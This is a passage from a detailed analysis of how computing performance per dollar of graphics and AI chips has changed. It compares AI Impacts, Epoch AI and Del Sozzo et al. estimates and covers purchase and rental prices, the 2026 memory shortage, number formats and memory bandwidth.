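The second set used selling prices and measured speeds. PassMark, a benchmarking company, publishes a list of the graphics chips with the highest scores per dollar, and AI Impacts collected old copies from an internet archive. Each copy used the prices of its own time, so an older card could appear once its price had fallen enough. The top entries changed erratically, so AI Impacts tracked the chip at the 95th percentile of the top 50 instead. Its score per dollar doubled every 3.7 years, or rose tenfold in about 12 years. This rate is within the range from the first method, which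 suggests that using peak speeds did not distort the FP32 trend much.

Neither set showed any slowing between 2011 and 2017. Both showed much slower improvement than the earlier trend of tenfold every four years, but AI Impacts noted that the earlier trend used slightly different measures, which might explain the difference. The study is therefore good evidence of a slow, steady rate after 2011, but weak evidence that the rate had fallen before then.

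AI Impacts also warned that it had made many errors and found them by looking for results that seemed unbelievable, so any remaining errors would tend to make the results look believable.

### 38,138 shop prices

For its next study, published in March 2020, AI Impacts collected 38,138 prices for 352 graphics chips from PassMark's website. The prices ran from 2011 to early 2020 and seemed to come from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. AI Impacts matched each price to the chip's peak speed.

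Some chips briefly appeared at very low prices. AI Impacts checked a few and concluded that the sellers had only one card or a small batch. It was trying to predict progress in AI, which a handful of bargains would not affect. So for each ten-day period, it removed the cheapest 5% of the data, measured in dollars per FLOP/s, and kept the cheapest remaining chip. For FP16, which fewer chips supported, it used 30-day periods. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these minimums.

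The table gives the tenfold times in years, with doubling times in brackets. Multiply-add means FP16 arithmetic on tensor units, or on ordinary units for chips without them.

| Number format | Launch prices | Selling prices to January 2020 | Selling prices to December 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 12.5 (3.8) | 17 (5.1) | 16 (4.8) |
| FP16 | 8 (2.4) | 10 (3.0) | 8 (2.4), but see below |
| FP16 multiply-add | 4 (1.2) | 4.5 (1.4) | no estimate |

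The selling-price data start in March 2011 for FP32 and in January 2015 for FP16. AI Impacts rounded its multiply-add result to 5 years in its summary.

AI Impacts calculated a 95% confidence interval of 16.3 to 18.1 years for the FP32 tenfold time by refitting the line to random samples of its data. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the same chip can be the best value for months, so neighbouring ten-day minimums are not independent. The estimate also depends on the choice of price data, which the interval doesn't account for. A second collection of prices, from European and American price-comparison sites, gave a tenfold time of about 12 years on its own and 16 when AI Impacts combined it with PassMark's. AI Impacts didn't trust the second collection, which included low-priced offers in 2014 for a card that came out in 2016.

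Selling prices fell more slowly than launch prices, partly because the launch-price series starts earlier, in 2007. When AI Impacts restricted that series to 2011–2019, the time for a tenfold drop rose from 12.5 to 13.5 years, which closed only part of the gap.

A discount at the start of the period could explain the rest. In early 2011, the best selling price per operation was about 26% below the best launch price, partly because the HD 5850 had become cheap. Over the next nine years or so, improving tenfold every 13.5 years produces 36% more growth than improving tenfold every 17 years. If the early discount had disappeared by 2020, that would account for almost all of the gap. AI Impacts doesn't give the discount at the end of the period, so this is a guess.

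### Cryptocurrency miners

The selling prices of graphics cards rose in 2017, which AI Impacts attributed to cryptocurrency miners buying them in large numbers. When it refitted the trend using only prices up to the end of 2016, the time for FP32 price-performance to improve tenfold fell from 17 years to 16. This suggests that mining explains little of the slow growth.

An inconsistency in the dates weakens this check. AI Impacts says the earlier FP32 line covers 2011 to 2016, but its note on the calculation refers to a trendline labelled 2015 to 2016. If the label is right, the 16-year figure is based on only two years of data.

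The FP16 version of the check contains an arithmetic slip. AI Impacts writes that prices fell about 14% a year in 2015–2016 and that this would produce a tenfold fall in about 8 years. At 14% a year, a tenfold fall takes

ln 10 / −ln(1 − 0.14) = 15.3 years.

A tenfold fall in 8 years is a decline of 25% a year, not 14%, so one of the two figures must be wrong. If the 14% is right, FP16 prices fell more slowly before the miners arrived than over the whole period, and AI Impacts' conclusion that the two trends were similar doesn't hold for FP16. Either way, two years of data are too few to settle the question.

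The fastest trend in the table, for multiply-add operations, also depends on one event, the introduction of tensor units. AI Impacts found that some chips with these units offered about three times as many multiply-add operations per dollar as earlier chips. At a tenfold gain every 4.5 years, operations per dollar would rise about 13-fold over the five years of data. Without the threefold jump, they would rise about fourfold, or tenfold in about 8 years, which is close to the ordinary FP16 trend. AI Impacts suspected that FP16's faster progress was also partly a one-time catch-up, as designers gave more of each chip to shorter number formats.

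Prices of other computer parts show similar shocks. Rik Blok tracked prices in local Canadian shops for decades. His *Trends in Computing (2011)*, later extended to January 2021, describes a setback in memory per dollar at the end of 2001, apparently due to price fixing. Hard-drive capacity per dollar grew exponentially until floods in Thailand disrupted production in late 2011. By January 2021 it was falling at a rate that would halve it in about seven years. His fits give most weight to the latest 18 months, so they are a poor guide to the long-run trend, but they show how far selling prices can depart from it.

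### Comparing the slow estimate with Epoch AI's

Epoch AI's 2022 study found that FP32 operations per dollar at launch prices doubled every 2.46 years. It also quotes the AI Impacts result as a doubling time of 4.4 years and a tenfold time of 14.7 years, but AI Impacts reported a tenfold time of 17 years, which gives a doubling time of 5.1 years.

The 4.4-year figure in Epoch AI's table may come from treating a 17% annual fall in price as a 17% annual rise in performance per dollar. AI Impacts wrote that the best FP32 price fell about 17% a year at launch prices. Growth of 17% a year gives a doubling time of 4.4 years and a tenfold time of 14.7 years, which are exactly the figures in the table. But when prices fall 17% a year, operations per dollar rise 20% a year and double in 3.7 years. If the table contains this error, it gives neither of AI Impacts' two FP32 results.

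AI Impacts' selling prices give a doubling time of 5.1 years, against Epoch AI's 2.46, a wider gap than Epoch AI's table suggests. The type of price explains less than half of the gap, since AI Impacts' launch prices for 2011–2019 give 4.1 years, only one year less than its selling prices. The remaining difference of about 1.6 years must come from the choice of cards and years. AI Impacts tracked the best-value cards, while Epoch AI averaged over all cards and included the fast growth before 2011.

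### What buyers of AI chips paid

Epoch AI has estimated what large buyers paid for 24 AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025. For Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, it used reported deals, statements by executives and the value of orders. It put Nvidia's H100, the most widely bought AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. The launch price was $34,000, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). At the estimated 2025 price, a large buyer got about 31% more operations per dollar from an H100 than at the launch price.

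Epoch AI then calculated, for each quarter,

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold).

The figure is bit-weighted performance averaged over all the money that buyers spent. A chip that nobody buys doesn't count, so the figure differs from both a best-value series and the 2022 study's average of models.

Epoch AI fitted a line to the 12 quarters and found that performance per dollar grew 49% a year in constant dollars, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% interval is 36% to 66%, or doubling times of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Growth was only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100. The share of spending that went to the H100 and the similar H200 fell from 72% in the first quarter of 2024 to 1% in the last quarter of 2025. The table shows the mix in that quarter.

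| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 1% |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 1.76 | 26% |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell) | 2.33 | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 3% |
| Others | 2.42 | 15% |

The data cover only three years and one change of generation, and the fitted rate depends on where that change falls. Between the first quarter and the last, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold in 2.75 years. That is 40% a year, or a doubling every 2.1 years, noticeably slower than the fitted line. A longer comparison supports the faster figure, though it uses only two chips. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, which is a doubling every 1.7 years over nine years.

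Google and Amazon designed the most cost-effective chips in the table and mostly did not sell them. Epoch AI priced these chips at what the companies paid their manufacturing partners, a price outside buyers could not get, whereas Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. The data also include the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market under US export controls. Buyers spent about $18 billion on it in 2024 and 2025, although it offered only about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. A series that tracked only the best-value chips would leave out the H20 and so overstate what its buyers got for their money.

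### Adding the server

Epoch AI notes that chip prices leave out the substantial cost of the servers, the networks that link them and the buildings that a data centre also needs. In another estimate, Epoch AI therefore took the release price of Nvidia's DGX server, which holds eight graphics chips, and divided it by eight. The resulting price per chip includes a share of the server and of the connections between the chips.

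*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) reported that, on this basis, performance per dollar grew around 30% a year. That is a doubling time of 2.6 years, about 50% longer than in the spending-weighted series. The paper was published in October 2024, before Blackwell chips came to dominate spending, so the two estimates cover different hardware as well as different costs. The server-based estimate also uses release prices.

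All these series also omit the cost of electricity. A chip that draws 1,000 watts continuously uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $876 at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Four years of electricity therefore adds about 12% to the price of a $30,000 chip. A $300 consumer card that draws 150 watts continuously uses $131 of electricity a year, which exceeds the card's price after about 2.3 years. A best-value series based on purchase prices therefore overstates the value of cheap cards that run all day.

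Leaving out electricity has less effect on growth rates for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that power use per dollar of AI chips has stayed roughly flat. If so, electricity adds a similar percentage to the cost of each generation. Epoch AI also says that energy efficiency improves about 40% a year and doubles about every 2.7 years, but at 40% a year it would double in 2.1 years. The 2.7-year figure fits better with flat power use per dollar, since Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s.

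### The choice of price index

Most of these estimates adjust for inflation, but not all with the same index. AI Impacts used US consumer prices, as did Our World in Data for its launch-price series and Epoch AI for its spending-weighted estimate. For its server-based estimate, Epoch AI used a producer price index for the data industry and converted everything to October 2022 prices, the month Nvidia released the H100.

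Adjusting for inflation makes little difference in the spending-weighted series. Price-performance grows 45% a year in current dollars and 49% in constant dollars, so the doubling time falls from 1.9 to 1.7 years. Epoch AI gives no current-dollar rate for the server-based series. If it were 27% a year, the doubling time in constant dollars would be 2.8 years using a price index that rose 1% a year and 2.4 years using one that rose 5%.

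The inflation adjustment changes the doubling time more when growth is slow. AI Impacts' FP32 doubling time of 5.1 years corresponds to growth of about 14.5% a year in constant dollars. If consumer prices rose 2% a year, the doubling time in current dollars would be 6.0 years.

The right price index depends on the question. Adjusting by consumer prices shows how much other consumption a buyer gives up, which suits a comparison with Kurzweil's constant-dollar charts. An industry index shows whether chips became cheaper relative to the other things the industry sells. An index for computing hardware would suit neither purpose, because it falls as computers improve and would cancel out much of the progress the series is supposed to measure.

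### The memory shortage of 2026

The selling prices of graphics cards rose much faster than inflation in 2026, mainly because of a shortage of memory chips. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make on the same production lines as the ordinary memory in consumer hardware. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) reports that three companies make about 90% of the world's ordinary memory. They have moved production to high-bandwidth memory, which sells for roughly 30% more. AI data centres were expected to take about 70% of the memory supply in 2026.

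Graphics-card prices rose in two waves. The average price went up 15% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Some prices then fell slightly in the first half of the year. TechSpot's *Graphics Card Prices Are Rising Fast (Again)* (2026) found a 15% rise between July and August, and TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) put the increase at 35% over three months. In October, cards cost on average 44% more than their launch prices, according to Hardware Unboxed figures reported in the Russian-language article *Видеокарты дорожают и не собираются останавливаться* (2026).

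TechSpot tracks each card's lowest in-stock price in each of ten countries. This suits a best-value series better than an average price, but a single shop's stock can change that price. The table uses TechRadar's summary of TechSpot's US prices for October 2026. The last column compares how many operations a dollar bought at those prices and at each card's launch price.

| Nvidia card | Price above launch price | Operations per dollar |
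|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti, 8 GB | 40% | 71% |
| RTX 5050 | 68% | 60% |
| RTX 5080 | 120% | 45% |
| RTX 5090 | 370% | 21% |

The figure for the RTX 5090 is uncertain because few shops had the card in stock. Engadget cites a price tracker that put its price at about $6,900, roughly 250% above the launch price. At that price, a dollar bought less than a third as much computing as it would have at the launch price.

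In Epoch AI's 2022 study, the price-performance of the best-value cards doubled every 2.95 years at launch prices. At that rate, a 44% price increase cancels about a year and a half of progress. At AI Impacts' slower rate for selling prices, the same increase cancels 2.7 years.

Buyers could avoid some of the increase by choosing a different card. In Germany, the price of the RTX 5090 rose 132% between November 2025 and October 2026, while that of AMD's Radeon RX 9070 rose 28%. These figures from the German website 3DCenter appear in *За год видеокарты Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 подорожали в Европе* (2026). Prices rose most for cards with 16 gigabytes of memory or more, and the 16-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti went up more than 70%. A best-value series would therefore drop by less than the average price increase implies, but buyers who need a lot of memory would have fewer ways to avoid the increase.

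The shortage's effect on the long-run trend depends on how long it lasts. Engadget reports that the chairman of the memory maker SK Hynix expects production to lag demand by 20% until at least 2030, whereas the chief executive of the computer maker Acer thinks prices could level off in 2027. Both companies have an interest in their forecasts, because expectations of scarcity help memory makers and hurt computer makers.

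### Rental prices

Many AI developers rent chips by the hour, so for them price-performance means operations per dollar of rent. In its 2017 study, AI Impacts found that the price of one type of cloud machine, under the same three-year contract, fell from $1.17 an hour in April 2015 to $0.62 in October 2017. Operations per rental dollar were therefore doubling about every 2.7 years, faster than operations per dollar of purchased graphics chips. But AI Impacts didn't consider cloud rental a competitive way to buy computing, because the starting price was so high.

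SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, so a rental dollar bought 28% less computing on the same chip. At $1.70, a customer would pay the chip's 2025 price of $26,000 in about 21 months of continuous use, and at $2.35 in about 15.

H100 rents rose because demand from AI companies grew faster than supply. Most observers had expected rents to fall as Blackwell chips, which give more computing for the money, came into use. Server makers also raised prices by more than their memory costs had gone up, and some cloud companies responded by delaying new data centres. SemiAnalysis found that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier, so before adjusting for inflation, they were getting no more operations per rental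 dollar.

SemiAnalysis builds its index from a monthly survey of more than 100 companies and checks it against actual deals. It distrusts advertised prices because cloud companies negotiate most contracts privately and change their posted rates only occasionally. The company also sells rental data and helps arrange deals, so it has a commercial interest in the market it describes.

Advertised rents still show which chips became more expensive to rent. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks 17 chip models at 75 companies. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median advertised rent for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour. For older chips, it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. For the newest group, it rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but that group includes the RTX 5090, which Nvidia had not yet released in October 2024. Part of that increase therefore comes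 from a change in the chips on offer, so operations per dollar did not necessarily fall by the same proportion.

Short-term rents are even more volatile. Tunguz (2026) reports in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* that the rent for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks from early March 2026. Its premium over the older H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80, so the H200's rent rose from about $2.03 to $3.15. Both chips therefore delivered much less computing per dollar, a change that launch prices and yearly averages would not show.

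Purchase prices for new AI servers are likely to rise too. Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that Nvidia had told large customers to expect increases of more than 15% on servers shipping in early 2027. The Information, a technology news site, put the figure at around 17%, according to *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026). Both outlets attributed the increase to memory costs. A 17% increase would cancel about five months of progress at the spending-weighted rate of 49% a year, or about seven months at the server-based rate of 30%. Epoch AI's spending-weighted series ends in December 2025, so it includes neither this increase nor the rest of the 2026 shortage.

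## How number formats and memory change the rate

Studies of graphics chips disagree partly because they define an operation differently. AI Impacts found that operations per dollar took about 17 years to grow tenfold in FP32, 10 years in FP16 and 5 years for FP16 multiply-add steps. Epoch AI, using launch prices, found similar growth in FP16 and FP32. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared formats in the most detail, using data on 102 Nvidia datacenter chips released from 2007 to 2025. They also tracked memory, which often limits how much of a chip's speed a program can use.

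### Why shorter numbers are faster

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a significand that holds its digits. The significand has 53 bits in FP64 (about 16 decimal digits), 24 bits in FP32 (about 7 digits) and 11 bits in FP16 (about 3 digits). An FP4 number can take at most 16 different values.

A multiplier circuit works much like multiplication on paper: it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Its size therefore grows roughly with the square of the significand's length. Multiplying two FP64 numbers takes 2,809 one-bit products, compared with 576 for FP32 and 121 for FP16.

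Speed rises less than these figures suggest because the wires and storage around the multiplier grow only in proportion to the total number of bits. A path that carries 64 bits per clock tick can deliver one FP64 number, two FP32 numbers or sixteen FP4 numbers, so halving the bits usually doubles the speed. Likewise, Nvidia's B300 of 2025 can read 7.7 trillion bytes per second from memory, which is 1.9 trillion FP32 numbers or 15.4 trillion FP4 numbers.

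Designers can also give up speed in one number format to gain it in another. The B200 of 2024 peaks at 40 trillion FP64 operations per second and 10,000 trillion in FP4. A year later, the B300 reached 14,000 trillion in FP4 but only about 1.25 trillion in FP64. Del Sozzo and colleagues think Nvidia reused the transistors for shorter formats because AI work does not need FP64.

These gains are limited. Going from FP32 to FP4 takes three halvings, which make a chip about eight times as fast. Spread over ten years, that adds 23% a year to measured growth, and then the gain stops. Four bits can be halved only twice more, and Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that formats will keep shrinking. The B300 also has almost no FP64 hardware left to remove. Denser transistors, by contrast, can bring a new gain with each generation of manufacturing.

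### Growth per dollar in Nvidia's datacenter chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated speed per dollar from launch prices and, for chips with tensor units, the speed of those units. Some newer chips have sparsity support, which doubles peak speed by skipping zeros when at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero. Because this only helps with such data, the study reports rates with and without it.

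The table shows the results. The last column assumes inflation of 2.5% a year, because the study uses current dollars.

| Per dollar of launch price | Growth per year | Doubling time | Doubling time after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 with sparsity | 50% | 1.7 years | 1.6 years |
| FP16 | 41% | 2.0 years | 1.9 years |
| FP32 with sparsity | 40% | 2.1 years | 1.9 years |
| FP32 | 31% | 2.6 years | 2.4 years |
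| FP64, chips with many FP64 units | about 22% (estimate) | 3.5 years | 3.1 years |
| FP64, chips with few FP64 units | 4.9% | 14.4 years | 9.6 years |
| Memory capacity | 9.1% | 8.0 years | 6.2 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.8% | 9.2 years | 6.9 years |

The estimate for chips with many FP64 units comes from two other growth rates in the study. Their FP64 speed grew about 40% a year and launch prices across all chips rose 14.8%, so speed per dollar grew about 1.40 / 1.148 − 1, or 22%. The same calculation gives 41% for FP16, 32% for FP32 and 4.6% for chips with few FP64 units, all within one percentage point of the published rates. The 22% estimate would be less accurate if prices of chips with many FP64 units rose at a different rate from the rest.

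These calculations leave out about a third of the 102 chips because they have no usable price. Nvidia usually announces no official price for its top datacenter chips, and large customers negotiate their own prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the launch price of such a chip more of a theoretical notion than a published number.

Performance per dollar grew about two to three percentage points a year more slowly in the top-performance series than in the full set. The fastest chips gained speed sooner, but their launch prices rose 22.7% a year, compared with 14.8% for all datacenter chips.

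### The effect of tensor units

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT compare their estimates with Epoch AI's. In FP32, operations per dollar grew 30% a year in Epoch AI's data and 31% in theirs. In FP16, the figures are 30% and 41%. The close match in FP32 is partly a coincidence, because the two groups count different operations. Epoch AI analyses tensor units separately, while Del Sozzo and colleagues switch to them as soon as they become available, arguing that tensor units compete with the chip's other arithmetic units for space.

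Tensor units process 32-bit numbers in a format called TF32, which the study counts as FP32. TF32 covers the same range as FP32 but has only the precision of FP16. Growth in the FP32 series since Nvidia added TF32 in 2020 therefore comes largely from less precise arithmetic.

The growth rate between the study's first and last top chips depends heavily on whether tensor units are counted. The C870 of 2007 cost about $1,500 and did 346 billion FP32 operations per second, or 231 million per dollar. The B300 appears in the data at $55,000. Its tensor units do 1,125 trillion operations per second, or 20 billion per dollar, and its ordinary units do about 80 trillion, or 1.5 billion per dollar. Over 18 years, FP32 operations per dollar grew 89-fold with tensor units included, doubling every 2.8 years, and 6.3-fold without them, doubling every 6.8 years.

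The FP16 series contains a similar jump. Nvidia's datacenter chips had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so the study uses their FP32 speeds for those years. FP16 hardware arrived in 2016 and tensor units in 2017, and together they raised FP16 speed roughly tenfold. At 41% a year, operations per dollar grow about 485-fold in 18 years. Removing a one-time tenfold gain leaves 48-fold growth, a doubling every 3.2 years instead of every two. This is a severe adjustment because Nvidia has kept improving tensor units, but it gives a better idea of the growth that could continue without another new kind of circuit.

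Studies that leave out tensor units also find slower growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues discuss a 2025 paper by Martin Baily, David Byrne and colleagues, which covers many types of Nvidia and AMD graphics chips and counts only ordinary FP32 arithmetic. The paper reports that speed grew 23% a year, prices fell 1% a year and the price per operation fell about 24% a year. But the first two figures imply that operations per dollar rose 24% a year, which is a 19% fall in the price per operation. At that rate, operations per dollar double every 3.2 years, rather than the 2.5 years implied by a 24% fall.

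### Huang's law

In 2018 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced a "new law" of computing. According to The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*, he said that Nvidia's chips had become 25 times as fast in five years, a doubling every 1.1 years, while Moore's law would have delivered a tenfold gain, a doubling every 1.5 years. Others soon called this Huang's law. Epoch AI cites it as an example of speculation that graphics chips improve unusually quickly. In Epoch AI's own data, FP32 speed doubles every 2.31 years, a gain of 4.5 times in five years.

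Huang's original figure described molecular simulations, so it measured the speed of real programs. Nvidia credited its "supercharged law" to system design, software and algorithms as well as the chip. Better software can make a program faster even when the chip's peak speed stays the same.

Nvidia's *Heeding Huang’s Law* reports that a single chip became 1,000 times as fast at AI inference (running a trained model) over a decade. A June 2024 version from Nvidia claims about the same gain in eight years, comparing the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion FP16 operations per second, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion FP4 operations per second with sparsity. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this eight-year gain is growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years. Their own fastest speed trend is 73% a year, for FP16 with sparsity.

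The 1,000-fold gain includes several one-time steps. Sparsity accounts for a factor of 2 and the move from FP16 to FP4 for about 4, which leaves a 132-fold gain. The V100 of 2017, the first chip with tensor units, did about 125 trillion FP16 operations per second, 6.6 times as many as the P100. Excluding that step too leaves about a 20-fold gain from 2017 to 2024, or 53% a year.

Huang's law also leaves out price. If launch prices for top chips rose at their average rate of 22.7% a year, the remaining 53% annual growth in speed becomes about 25% annual growth in speed per dollar, which doubles every 3.1 years. That is nearly four times the doubling time Nvidia's comparison implies.

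### One pair of chips, measured six ways

The P100 and the B300 show how much the choice of measure changes the result. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300, a version of the B300 that Nvidia sells with its own processor, costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price after adjusting for inflation. The table divides each gain in speed by 5.5. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, or trillions of bits per second in the bit-weighted row.

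| Measure | P100 (2016) | B300 (2025) | Speed | Speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 4.7 | 1.25 | 0.27 times | 0.05 times |
| FP32, ordinary units | 9.3 | 80 | 8.6 times | 1.6 times |
| FP32, tensor units where available | 9.3 | 1,125 | 121 times | 22 times |
| FP16 | 18.7 | 2,250 | 120 times | 22 times |
| Bit-weighted, shortest format | 299 | 56,000 | 187 times | 34 times |
| Operations in shortest format | 18.7 (FP16) | 14,000 (FP4) | 749 times | 136 times |

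Over nine years, price-performance doubled every 1.3 years in the shortest format, every 1.8 years in bit-weighted terms and every 2.0 years in FP16. In FP32 on ordinary units, it grew at a rate that would double it in 14 years. In FP64, it fell by 95%.

With the B300's FP8 speed, the bit-weighted gain per dollar would be 22-fold, the same as for FP16. The chip's unusually high FP4 speed therefore accounts for the whole difference between 22-fold and 34-fold. Epoch AI's published 37-fold gain is slightly higher because the GB300 is a little faster than the B300.

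The price is less certain than the speeds. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $42,000 for the GB300, while Del Sozzo and colleagues appear to use $55,000 for the B300. The higher price would reduce every gain in the last column by about a quarter, so the gain would be 17-fold for FP16 and only 1.2-fold for ordinary FP32.

The starting year also affects the rate. The P100 was Nvidia's last datacenter design without tensor units, so a comparison that starts with it includes their full effect. FP16 speed rose 120-fold in the nine years from the P100 to the B300, but 18-fold in the eight years from the V100 to the B300.

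### The decline of FP64

Scientists still need FP64 for many simulations of weather, materials and airflow, because rounding errors build up over billions of steps. The FP64 speed of Nvidia's top chips peaked at 67 trillion operations per second, on the tensor units of the 2022 H100, and has since fallen.

The growth rate for chips with many FP64 units leaves out this fall from 40 to 1.25 trillion operations per second. Del Sozzo and colleagues put a chip in that group only if each of its processing blocks has more than 8 FP64 units. The B300 has too few, so it is in the other group. A laboratory that bought Nvidia's top chip each year would have experienced the full decline.

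The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision* compares the prices of FP64 arithmetic up to May 2025. Its table gives the cost per trillion FP64 operations per second at peak speed.

| Chip | Ordinary units | Tensor units |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X (2021) | $209 | $104 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | $582 | $291 |
| AMD MI300X (2023) | $275 | $138 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | $875 | $875 |

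The MI250X was the cheapest on both measures, so a best-value FP64 series built from these chips would have set no new record after 2021. AMD's later chip is much faster than the MI250X, but its price is higher by a larger factor.

Several of the prices are estimates, and the H100's looks low. It works out to about $19,500, while Epoch AI estimates that large buyers paid $30,000 in 2023. At $30,000, the H100 would cost $896 per trillion operations on ordinary units, about the same as the B200, and $448 on tensor units, half as much as the B200. The rise in Nvidia's FP64 price is therefore well supported only for programs that can use tensor units.

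Graphics chips have also lost part of their price advantage over ordinary processors in FP64. The Next Platform puts a 128-core AMD server processor at $1,174 per trillion FP64 operations per second, only about a third more than the B200. At Epoch AI's implied price, the B300 costs about $33,600 per trillion, nearly 30 times as much as the AMD processor.

Prices of whole supercomputers cover a longer period. The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant* compares the Cray-1A of 1977 with Discovery, a machine due at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2028. It expects Discovery to have 42.5 billion times the FP64 speed at 109 times the inflation-adjusted cost, so speed per dollar would double every 1.8 years on average. The estimate relies on a guess that Discovery will cost $4 billion. The outlet had also read that it might cost only $500 million,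 which would shorten the doubling time to 1.6 years.

The half-century average is a poor guide to recent years. El Capitan, already running at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, offers the most FP64 speed for the money of the machines compared, apart from one supercomputer that Intel sold at a heavy loss. The Next Platform expects a $200 million budget to buy much less FP64 speed on ordinary units in future machines. One reader estimated that Discovery and two other new systems cost 8 to 13 times as much per FP64 operation as the long-term trend implies, and attributed the difference to an "AI tax" on graphics chips.

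### What a 4-bit operation is worth

Gains in short formats are real for AI companies because neural networks tolerate rounding well. A company that serves a model in FP4 instead of FP16 can run more of it on the same chip. A price-performance series limited to FP64 would show computing becoming far more expensive, even though these companies' costs per operation had fallen sharply. The forecasts in Kurzweil's 1999 book also assumed specialised neural-network chips, so FP64 would be an unreasonably strict test of them.

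An FP4 operation does much less work than the operations on the older charts. Nordhaus measured computers by how quickly they add 32-bit numbers. Bit-weighting counts a 32-bit operation as eight 4-bit ones. That is about right for addition, but it overrates short formats for multiplication, because multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers with 4-bit multipliers takes 8 × 8 = 64 small products, plus the additions that combine them.

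Programmers can recover some of the lost accuracy in software. The Next Platform describes the Ozaki method, which emulates FP64 arithmetic on 8-bit integer units. A 53-bit significand takes seven 8-bit pieces, so one multiplication can require up to 49 small products. A program can also do most of its calculations in a short format and use FP64 only for the steps that need it. Such methods let scientific users benefit from the growth in low-precision speed, but they gain much less than the peak figures suggest.

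Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that shorter formats also make AI models less accurate, and that the methods for limiting the loss take extra work and often suit only particular data. A company that has to use FP8 to keep its model accurate gets none of the B300's advantage in FP4.

Long-run comparisons are safest with a series in one fixed number format and a separate series for each shorter format. Joining FP32 speeds from 2010 to FP4 speeds from 2025 combines a fall in the price of computing with a change in what counts as a computation. The joined series is also a poor basis for forecasts, because the number of bits cannot fall eightfold again in the next fifteen years.

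### Memory per dollar

Memory per dollar has grown much more slowly than FP16 or FP32 arithmetic per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues measure memory per dollar as the memory on a chip's card divided by the price of the whole card, so the figure does not show the price of the memory chips. Capacity per dollar doubled every 8 years and bandwidth (the bytes a chip can read or write per second) per dollar every 9.2 years. For the fastest chip of each year, the doubling times were more than 12 years.

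High-bandwidth memory, which makers stack and place beside the processor, sped up the growth of bandwidth per dollar but slowed the growth of capacity per dollar. In 2016 Nvidia's P100 could read up to 732 billion bytes per second, more than twice as many as the M10, the fastest card of the company's previous design, but it had only 16 gigabytes of memory, against the M10's 32. Bandwidth per dollar grew 4.7% a year on cards with ordinary graphics memory and 7.8% across both types. Capacity per dollar grew 11.4% a year on cards with ordinary memory and 9.1% across both types, because the newer memory went into more expensive cards.

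The gap matters because a chip can't do arithmetic on numbers that have not arrived. A simple rule gives the maximum speed of a program:

speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (bandwidth × operations per byte read).

Multiplying a large FP32 matrix by a single column of numbers uses each matrix entry once, for one multiplication and one addition, so the program does two operations for every four bytes it reads. The C870 could read 76.8 billion bytes per second, enough for 38 billion operations per second, or 11% of its peak. The B300 can read 7.7 trillion bytes per second, enough for 3.9 trillion operations per second, which is 4.8% of the peak of its ordinary units and 0.3% of the peak of its tensor units.

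On this task, the B300 is about 100 times as fast as the C870 but costs about 37 times as much. Operations per dollar therefore rose only 2.7-fold in 18 years, doubling about every 12 years. Switching from FP32 to FP4 would let the B300 read eight times as many numbers per second, but this too is a one-time gain.

Other programs, such as those that multiply large matrices, do far more operations per byte because each number is used in many products while it stays in the chip's own fast memory. Training AI models is largely this kind of work. Running a model for many users at once also allows reuse, because the chip can apply the same stored numbers to every request. To stay fully busy, the B300 still needs to do about 290 FP16 operations for every byte it reads, whereas the C870 needed 4.5 in FP32. FP16 speed per unit of bandwidth grew 32.5% a year across the whole data set, so it has become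 steadily harder for programs to reach peak speed.

Supercomputer benchmarks show how large the loss can be. LINPACK, which solves linear equations, reuses its data heavily. HPCG uses matrices that are mostly zeros, as many physical simulations do, and spends much of its time waiting for memory. A reader commenting on The Next Platform's comparison of chips put HPCG speed at about 1% of LINPACK speed on Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD graphics chips, and about 3% on Fugaku and Crossroads, which have only ordinary processors. HPCG's share of peak speed would be smaller still, because LINPACK also runs below peak.

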